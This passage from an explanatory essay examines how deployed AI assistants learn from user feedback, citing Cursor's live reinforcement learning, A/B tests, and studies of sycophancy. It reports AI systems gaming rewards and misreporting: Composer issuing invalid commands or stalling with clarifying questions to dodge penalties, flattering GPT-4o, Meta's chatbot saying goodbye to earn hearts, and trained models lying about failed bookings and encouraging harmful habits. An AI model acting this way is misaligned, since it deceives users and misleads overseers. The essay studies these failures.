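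The obedience constraint accounts for users who respond rationally to an honest policy. Ballyk's game suggests that an operator must also account for users who suspect the recommendation comes from a seller. If users can't tell an assistant from an advertiser, the assistant can explore less, even if it never advertises anything.

### How often people follow wrong advice from AI

Experiments with chatbots point to the opposite problem. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave report three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. The questions were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to show whether people think past their first intuition. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one, chosen at random.

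Compared with people who worked alone, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). On these figures, consulting the chatbot improves accuracy on average if it is right more than three eighths of the time. Because that threshold is low, habitually following the chatbot's advice can be sensible even if it leads people to accept many wrong answers.

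The more important figure for an exploring system is how well people tell good advice from bad. In one experiment with 359 participants, reported in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, people followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they accepted wrong advice far more often than they rejected right advice.

People rejected wrong advice more often when they were offered a bonus and given immediate feedback, but they still accepted more than half of it. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was correct. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

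The figures from these puzzles are hard to apply to exploratory recommendations. People who think carefully about a puzzle can check the answer before accepting it, but they can't check beforehand whether an untried restaurant is good, so they may catch even fewer bad recommendations. They also rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in the third experiment, because a diner who has a dull meal doesn't learn what the usual restaurant would have been like that evening. But people know their own tastes and usual options well, and may stick to them more firmly than to their answer to a puzzle.

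### Refusing too much and following too much

Users who refuse advice slow the learning but don't always stop it. If one user in ten accepts an exploratory recommendation, the system needs ten attempts on average to get a result. If rewards are noisy and it needs a hundred results, that takes about a thousand attempts. Refusals stop the learning only if everyone refuses for the same reason, such as a news story revealing that the app experiments on its users.

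The results may also be misleading if the few users who accept advice are unusual. They may be more adventurous than other users, which brings back the problem of biased data from volunteers. And users who refuse all advice lose its benefits.

Users who follow every recommendation cause no such trouble for the system, which can explore at any speed. But they lose the protection that the obedience constraint was meant to give. In the theory, a system that explores too much loses its users, so it has an incentive to keep to the constraint. That incentive disappears if people follow the advice anyway. The system could always recommend B to the second user, or even option C, which a user who reasoned as the model assumes would never accept.

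Ziegler's figures show how weak the incentive may be. Suppose that 78% of second users accept B when the system recommends it half the time that A is worth 8, and that 66% accept when it always does so. The chance of a trial when A is worth 8 then rises from 39% to 66%. The system loses some followers by breaking the constraint, but it gets many more trials. (The rates come from a different game with fairly small losses, and a system that gave much worse advice might lose more people.)

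If users follow advice too readily, the operator would have to impose the obedience constraint on itself, by calculating how much exploration a careful user would accept and doing no more than that. An auditor could check this calculation, but the users' compliance would not prove that the advice was fair.

Individual rationality doesn't have this weakness, because the limit it sets doesn't depend on what users will accept. The main algorithm of Bahar and colleagues even relies on users readily following its advice. Selective disclosure of reviews also assumes less about users, since Immorlica and colleagues need them only to respond sensibly to the ratings they see.

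Most services will have both sceptical and trusting users. PsyPost reports that high trust in AI made people more vulnerable to wrong answers. If an assistant sends exploratory recommendations to everyone, the sceptical users will refuse them and the trusting ones will do most of the exploring. If it also learns who tends to accept and aims its experiments at those people, it would learn faster but concentrate the losses on the users who trust it most.

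## How deployed assistants learn from their users

Cursor's Tab feature continually experiments on programmers. Each time someone types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next edit. If it shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the system handled more than 400 million requests a day.

### Code suggestions

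The options here are suggested edits, and the default is to show nothing and let the programmer type. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward from showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth showing only if p is above 25%. (The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

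Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model chooses at random according to its own probabilities, and training then makes choices that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely. The average change follows

E[reward × gradient of log Pr(choice)]

Suppose the model shows a suggestion in 10% of the situations where it could, and programmers would accept it 40% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the model shows the suggestion 100 times. With a reward of 0.75 for each acceptance and −0.25 for each rejection, the total is 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.25 = 15, so training makes the suggestion more common. If programmers would accept it only 10% of the time, the total is −15 and the suggestion becomes rarer. If the model never showed it, there would be no evidence of whether programmers would accept it, which is how the greedy policy gets stuck. A filter that hides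 every suggestion with a low predicted chance of acceptance has the same weakness. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used such a filter in 2022, with a cutoff of 15%.

Unsuccessful trials briefly distract programmers, but each does little harm because programmers can read the code before accepting it. Cursor's penalty for a rejected suggestion is a third the size of its reward for an accepted one. But Cursor chose these values to set a target for the accept rate, and they don't measure how much an interruption harms a programmer.

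Each training step needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor keeps deploying new versions. Releasing a version and collecting the results takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests. The trained model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement is almost entirely that they see fewer suggestions they don't accept.

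### A coding agent trained on live use

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated training environments reproduce the computer well but do a poor job of reproducing its user. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and deploys it if the tests show no significant regression. The full cycle takes about five hours.

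Cursor also compared versions in an A/B test, giving them to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

A bad edit from an agent can do far more harm than a bad suggestion. Some of the harm came from mistakes in training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

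Users with hard tasks bore these losses, which did not come from testing a promising option. A check of individual rationality (IR) based on the model's expected reward would have missed them, because that expected reward was high under the faulty reward function. A limit on the group's total loss would have counted them only if Cursor had measured how useful the responses actually were.

### Two answers side by side

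Chat services sometimes show a user two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Google occasionally does this in AI Studio, its tool for developers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists such comparisons among the data the company uses to judge new versions of ChatGPT, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and patterns of use.

This is the most open kind of exploration in these products, since the user can see that a test is under way. It may even leave the user better off if one answer comes from the current model. Suppose the current model's answer is worth 8, like option A in the earlier example, and the new model's answer is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, like option B. A user who always picks the better answer gets 8.8 on average, 0.8 more than without the test.

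That gain depends on the user's ability to recognise the better answer. If they pick it with probability c, they get

3.2 + 5.6c

on average, which is at least 8 only if c is at least 6/7. This may be realistic for a choice between two drafts of an email. It is less so for medical advice, or for code whose faults appear a week later.

Reading two answers also takes time. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a ChatGPT user complains that the tests interrupt detailed work and put long answers in narrow boxes. This is one person's complaint, but a record of which answers people preferred would not show such problems.

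### New versions for a few users first

When a company releases a new model, the option it tests is a whole model version. OpenAI first runs a candidate through automated evaluations, trials by its own experts and safety tests. If the candidate looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, then decides whether to release it to everyone.

This way of choosing versions is close to the greedy policy. OpenAI exposes users only to candidates it believes may be better than the current model, so by its own estimate it is probably not giving them a worse one. The drawback is also the same, since a version that the offline evaluations underrate never reaches users, and OpenAI never learns that they would have preferred it.

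A small test also protects the group's total. If a share s of users receives a version worth only a fraction v of the old one, the total falls by a fraction

s × (1 − v)

With 1% of users in the test, even a worthless version lowers the total by only 1%, well within the 5% allowance used earlier, though those users could still lose everything. The larger risk to the group comes after the test, when a new version reaches everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o to all users over two days, then withdrew it for being too flattering. The full rollback took about a day. OpenAI has since said it will sometimes add an earlier phase for volunteers, who would know they were testing something but might not react as typical users would.

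An assistant can also choose between models separately for each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. This fits the theory unusually well, because there are only a few options and many people try each one. A user who gets a poor fast answer and switches provides evidence about both models but loses the time spent on the first. OpenAI later removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans and made a fast model their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

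Users can also lose from changes that nobody intended as experiments. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in the spring of 2026 to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | A bug kept clearing it on every turn |
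| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | One broader evaluation later fell by 3% |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. Users put up with the problems while Anthropic looked for the cause. Anthropic learned from their reports and later reset usage limits for all subscribers, which compensated everyone equally, whether they had lost a day's work or noticed nothing.

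Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Someone who leaves can't recover an earlier loss from later improvements. Fortune also mentions a separate change that Anthropic's head of growth described as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. Under a promise about each person's running total of gains and losses, newcomers would be the wrong people to test on because they have no past gains to offset a loss, even though they have no habits to disrupt.

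### Learning from conversations that have already happened

An assistant can also learn from records of past conversations, without showing anyone a new answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified users' messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of the messages retried the same request with some feedback, such as a demand for a longer essay, while only 1.25% were praise or thanks.

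In the first method, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer in response to the user's follow-up. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The other method doesn't need a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a second model, the reward model, scores them using a summary of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations. Training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

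Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta. Before training, an AI judge preferred its answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. After training on rewrites, and with the summary of the user's preferences available, this rose to 54.9%. Ten people judged 50 answers each and preferred the models trained by the two methods to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

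No user received an experimental answer during this training. The original users gave their feedback because ChatGPT had disappointed them, which would have happened anyway. The 64 answers are a form of exploration, but only the reward model evaluates them. The original difficulty was seeing only the result of the chosen option. The reward model can score every option, but its scores are predictions of what a user would think, and any error in them enters the training.

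The feedback was also about different answers from the ones the training corrected, because Jin and colleagues had replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The raw feedback was noisy too. The rewrites improved the judge's ratings by more than 20 points with a quality filter, but by only 2.5 without one. All the data were fixed in advance, so users never responded to an updated model. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from continuously training a deployed model on its own conversations, but users would then be exposed to each new version, as Cursor's are.

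Records can also help an operator decide whether to expose users to a new version. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes past conversations and replaces the old model's answer with one from the new model. It used about 1.3 million conversations from people who allow such use of their data, and measured how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour occurred. The predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be estimated as about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

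Replaying past conversations with a new model shows what it would write, but not how the user would have responded or whether the answer would have helped. Replays can catch known faults before they affect users, provided the faults aren't too rare. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding out whether the new model helps people still requires some of them to use it.

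### A memory for each user

When an assistant doesn't know what a user prefers, it can often just ask. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, designed an agent that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. If an instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it and it revises the notes at once. Each user's notes are separate, so the person who suffers from a mistake also benefits from the correction, and no one has to put up with mistakes just so the agent can learn to help someone else.

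Liang and colleagues count each wrong action as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0. Suppose that the agent performs T tasks, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. If the agent asks k questions before each ambiguous task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

K + γT / m^k

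For example, a user might give an assistant 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, and change preferences five times. If each question has four possible answers and we ignore constant factors, the assistant makes about 50 mistakes when it asks one question per ambiguous task, 12.5 when it asks two, and about 3 when it asks three. In each case, it makes five more mistakes after the preference changes.

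This measure leaves out the burden of answering questions. If answering a question is a twentieth as bad for the user as a mistake, the second question for each task is worth asking, since it adds a burden equal to 10 mistakes and prevents 37.5. The third adds the same burden but prevents only about 9 mistakes.

The tests used simulated users, most of them played by language models. In the household tests, 40 of these users asked a robot for things such as their favourite drink. In the shopping tests, 20 asked for products. The success rates below were measured without further feedback.

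| Agent | Household, first preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, first preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that only asked questions served its users worse after their preferences changed than the agent with no memory did. The question-asking agent had notes about its users, so it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking.

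Corrections prevented this, but the simulated users reliably supplied them, whereas real users may just fix the problem themselves or leave. Asking helps only with things the user knows. Someone can say they prefer tea when tired, but not which of two untested repairs will work on their computer.

### What the theory would need to know

The theory assumes a list of options whose values stay fixed. Tab and Composer have too many possible outputs to test one by one, but they can still learn because each result changes weights that also affect similar outputs. But a new version arrives every few hours, and a result from yesterday's version is weaker evidence about today's.

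The prior is the most troublesome requirement. To check lottery-level IR, an operator needs the probability and expected value of each possible answer. A language model samples its answers, so the operator can calculate the probabilities, but the model has no explicit prior from which to calculate the expected values. The operator therefore can't check the IR inequality directly. Tab comes closest to meeting the requirement because it has a clear threshold, but Jackson and colleagues presume only that the model forms some internal estimate of whether a programmer will accept a suggestion.

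An A/B test avoids this problem by measuring average results instead of relying on beliefs. In the earlier grids comparing IR with obedience, where each row was a different thing the system might know, the test estimates the grand total. If the operator also compares results within groups of similar requests, the test estimates something closer to the row totals. This might show that a new version helps with short scripts but harms work on large programs, even though the overall average improved.

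The test must also compare the assistant with what people would do without it. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compare a new version with the old one, as in conservative exploration. A version can therefore pass every comparison while some users would be better off working alone. For Tab, Cursor set the reward for showing nothing to zero rather than measuring how well programmers do without suggestions.

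Because the same people keep using these products, later gains can make up for a loss from an earlier trial. By Cursor's weights, showing a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance leaves a programmer worse off by 0.15 on average, and one later suggestion with a 40% chance makes up for that. If an agent ruins an afternoon's work, making up the loss takes longer.

### What operators promise and what they could show

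None of these operators promises that every user will do at least as well as they would alone. Their commitments are more limited, and testing a promise to users would require different records for each operator.

| System | What the operator or designer undertakes | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | No promise to users, but training aims for a target chance of acceptance | The estimated chance for each suggestion, and results from randomly chosen moments with no suggestion |
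| Composer | No significant regression in tests before deployment | Results from a random group that stays on an older version |
| ChatGPT | To block a launch over behaviour problems even if A/B results look good | The evidence and reasons behind each launch, and results for the users who tested it |
| Claude Code | Never to degrade models intentionally, and gradual release of changes that might reduce quality | What staff expected from each change, and who received it when |
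| Agent with per-user memory | A limit on mistakes, under the theorem's assumptions | Every question, mistake and correction, listed by user |

Anthropic's promise concerns intentions, so results alone can't show whether the company has kept it. Before Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, its internal tests had found that less reasoning meant slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Whether the change counts as an intentional degradation depends on how much a user minds waiting. A record made before the change could show how Anthropic weighed intelligence against speed, and users could then dispute that judgment.

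Checking a promise about results takes a lot of data. Suppose 5% of conversations contain a dissatisfied reply from the user, and a new version reduces that share by a relative 3.13%, the change Cursor reported for Composer. A standard test would need about 300,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large service can collect that many, and could then also detect harm of the same size.

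The same check is much harder for one person. A programmer who sees 500 suggestions and usually accepts 30% of them will accept about 150, give or take 10 by chance. A promise that nobody falls more than 5% behind would allow a shortfall of only 7.5 acceptances, less than the chance variation. After 10,000 suggestions, the chance variation is about 46 acceptances and the permitted shortfall is 150, so a real breach would be visible. But by then the programmer would have used dozens of versions of the model, and the operator would need to know what each of the earlier ones would have suggested.

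## Whether user feedback measures user benefit

With enough data, an operator can tell whether a change in acceptances is real or due to chance, but not whether accepting a suggestion helped the programmer. The theory leaves this problem out because its basic model assumes that the system records each user's reward, and every guarantee so far relies on that assumption. A real assistant records a *feedback signal*, such as a click, a rating or an accepted edit. This signal may differ from the *user benefit*, which is what the person gained or lost.

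### A check that passes while everyone loses

Suppose A is worth 8 and its users rate it 8. B is worth 0, but its users rate it 9, perhaps because it is a confident answer with a mistake they don't notice. A volunteer tries B and rates it 9. The system compares 9 with 8, classifies B as satisfying individual rationality (IR), and recommends it to everyone, leaving each user 8 worse off than with A.

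After a thousand users, the system has recorded a gain of 1,000 over the default option, while its users have lost 8,000. A stricter promise would not have protected them, because a strict fiduciary would have had to recommend B, which looked best on the data. A limit on the group's total loss would not have helped either, since B appears to add to the surplus every time.

Write S for the average feedback on an option and V for its average benefit, and call S − V the option's bias. The loss from recommending B instead of A is then

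V(A) − V(B) = [bias of B − bias of A] − [S(B) − S(A)]

which is 9 − 1 = 8 here. A bias that is the same for every option does no harm, because it cancels out. If the operator knew that B's extra bias could never exceed some limit, it could recommend B only when B's ratings led A's by at least that much. In this example the lead would have to be 9 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10.

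Adding users doesn't solve the problem, because B's average rating settles at 9. Exploring more can make it worse. The more options a system tries, the more likely it is to find one that users greatly overrate, which it then recommends to everyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

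OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent this. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

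The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs ratings, which training had already rewarded the model for. Answers that users overrated would score well in both training and the test. The system in the example makes the same mistake when it uses B's ratings both to choose B and to check that choice.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began the rollback the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

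In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Its second account, published on 2 May, added the details about reward signals and tests. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and give more weight to what expert testers notice. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes.

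### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of a feedback signal, because the versions it compared differed only in the weight given to that signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, even after adjusting for first-day use.

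A reward model trained on a million messages predicted the chance that a message would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The model therefore predicted hearts very well, but this doesn't show that it could predict whether an answer helped.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate model trained on expert annotators' judgments.

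| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. These hearts came from satisfied people who were already leaving, but the model learned from them to close the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives an example in which the model answers a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

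The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since few users send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data made little difference, so Meta relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone may benefit users there, but the experiment did not measure what happened to them afterwards.

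### When people prefer the advice that misleads them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how people rated advice and how it affected their judgment. They first tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

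Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either flattering or critical.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in those disputes also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. People trusted a reply less when they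 believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

An operator that relied on these ratings would choose the flattering chatbot. The case that this would harm users is strongest for the imagined disputes, because independent readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same paper that they deliberately asked about ambiguous ones, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments show that ratings can favour the worse adviser, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

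### From simulated users to real ones

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model is trained much harder to earn such ratings. They took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

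In another task, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some gave high ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage such habits. When only 2% of users rewarded this behaviour, it learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

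Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment showed what training on such feedback could do, but not how common such feedback is. Later evidence comes from real users. The goodbyes at Meta are a mild case of gaming in a live product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They flagged conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values.

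In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common of the three types. But in a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of any type received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted on the AI's words or judgments against their own values gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret. So people seem to penalise harm they notice. The comparison covers only people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer.

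Training on such ratings doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, a type of reward model, on 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't change the share of harmful ones much, although the raw ratings would suggest an increase.

### Users who say nothing

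Even with 28% more hearts, over 99.8% of Meta's messages would receive none. Silence would do little harm if the people who rate were typical. Suppose that A helps 80% of its users and B helps 50%. If 2% of users leave a rating whatever happened to them, the ratings show these shares correctly. Now suppose that most people whom B disappoints just leave, so that only 0.2% of them rate it. The share of B's ratings that are positive is then

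(0.5 × 2%) / (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2%) ≈ 91%

and B looks better than A, however many ratings the operator collects.

Users' replies provide more feedback than buttons do, but the few people who reply with praise are not typical either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, in two large collections of chats, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Some users praised the model for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

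### Waiting for the outcome

A user who rates advice before acting on it can only rate what they expect to happen, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy with shopping assistants. They trained one assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after a second model had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product had the feature the customer needed. If an assistant falsely claims that a television has the 8K resolution a customer needs, the claim can raise a rating given at the end of the conversation, but a customer who rates after the simulated purchase already knows that the television lacks it.

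They then tried both assistants on 200 real people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Buyers could also return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
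| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying a product that lacks the needed feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. People who used the first assistant would therefore have done better on average by buying nothing, yet their immediate ratings were slightly higher.

This is strong evidence for waiting, but the outcome in this setting was easy to simulate and check. Liang and colleagues expect more difficulty when advice has consequences that unfold in several stages. Waiting for real outcomes also slows training, which is a serious drawback for an operator such as Cursor that retrains on accepted suggestions every few hours.

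Later measures don't always capture benefit either. Operators can easily record whether someone comes back, but Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by continued use, it might reward the flattery it wanted to remove. Han and colleagues also report that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers than heart reactions are.

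### Experts and AI judges

Expert testers came closest to catching the GPT-4o problem, but they didn't identify it as sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled them. Expert auditors therefore need a list of faults to look for and the power to stop a launch, both of which OpenAI has since promised.

Experts can't read millions of conversations, so operators also use AI judges. Williams and colleagues had a judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

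Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found another weakness in AI judges. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, then asked two models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. Comments from real chats also helped both models.

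Don-Yehiya and colleagues then picked out the cases where only the answer written with the comment had fixed the error, and asked an AI judge which answer was better. The judge chose the corrected answer in 81% of cases for the smaller model but only 55% for the larger one. In real chats the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less reliable because the automatic check of whether an answer addressed the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators.

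An operator that replaced its users' comments with AI judges would lose information that the judges can't supply. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that poor judging has made such feedback look less useful than it is. A comment that identifies a mistake also gives a model something specific to check, unlike a heart reaction.

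### More signals and new users

Combining signals protects users if the signals go wrong in different ways. Suppose the operator in the example averages users' ratings with expert scores, giving the ratings a weight of w. If the experts correctly score A at 8 and B at 0, then B wins only if 9w is more than 8, so the ratings would need almost 90% of the weight. If B partly fools the experts and they score it at 7, B wins if

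9w + 7(1 − w) > 8

and the ratings need only just over half.

Small weights can change a model's behaviour. In Meta's middle version, hearts had 9% of the total weight (0.1 out of 1.1), and goodbyes nearly tripled. An operator could instead require a new option to match the default on every signal separately, so that high ratings can't make up for a low expert score. This would block B in both cases above. Han and colleagues suggest firm limits of this kind but did not test them.

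Operators can also test a model on people who supplied none of its training feedback. This shows whether the model has merely learned the quirks of earlier users, but it doesn't expose mistakes that new users make too. The participants in the shopping experiment were new to both assistants, and their immediate ratings did not reveal that one assistant was misleading people. Liang and colleagues found the difference only when they measured something other than those ratings.

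Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If an assistant costs 2% of its users 8 each and gives the rest a gain of 0.2, the average change is

0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 8 = +0.036

so it passes a test of average benefit, even if the test measures benefit perfectly. A test group of a thousand would include about 20 of the people who lose. To find them, the operator would have to examine results separately for users who might be vulnerable, or read the conversations themselves.

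### Where the signal is close to the benefit

Ratings are most trustworthy when the benefit is the experience itself and the user has already had it. A diner who rates a restaurant after the meal knows whether they enjoyed it. A navigation app doesn't need the driver's opinion, because it can measure how long the journey took, which is most of what a driver cares about.

Code is another good case because an assistant can run it and test whether it does what the user asked. Test results are better evidence than a programmer's decision to accept the code, but only if the tests cover what matters. In one of the planted errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe, a command meant to delete inactive accounts deletes every account. The faulty command would run without an error message and would pass a test that checked only whether the inactive accounts were gone. Training a model to pass such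 a test would also reward it for exploiting the gap in the test, much as training on hearts rewarded goodbyes.

User ratings are a poor measure of benefit for advice about relationships or health. The outcome may take months, other people and events affect it, and the user may never learn what different advice would have led to. These are also among the areas where Sharma and colleagues found the greatest potential for harm. An operator that has only ratings in these areas has no sound basis for an IR check.

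## How well people do without the assistant

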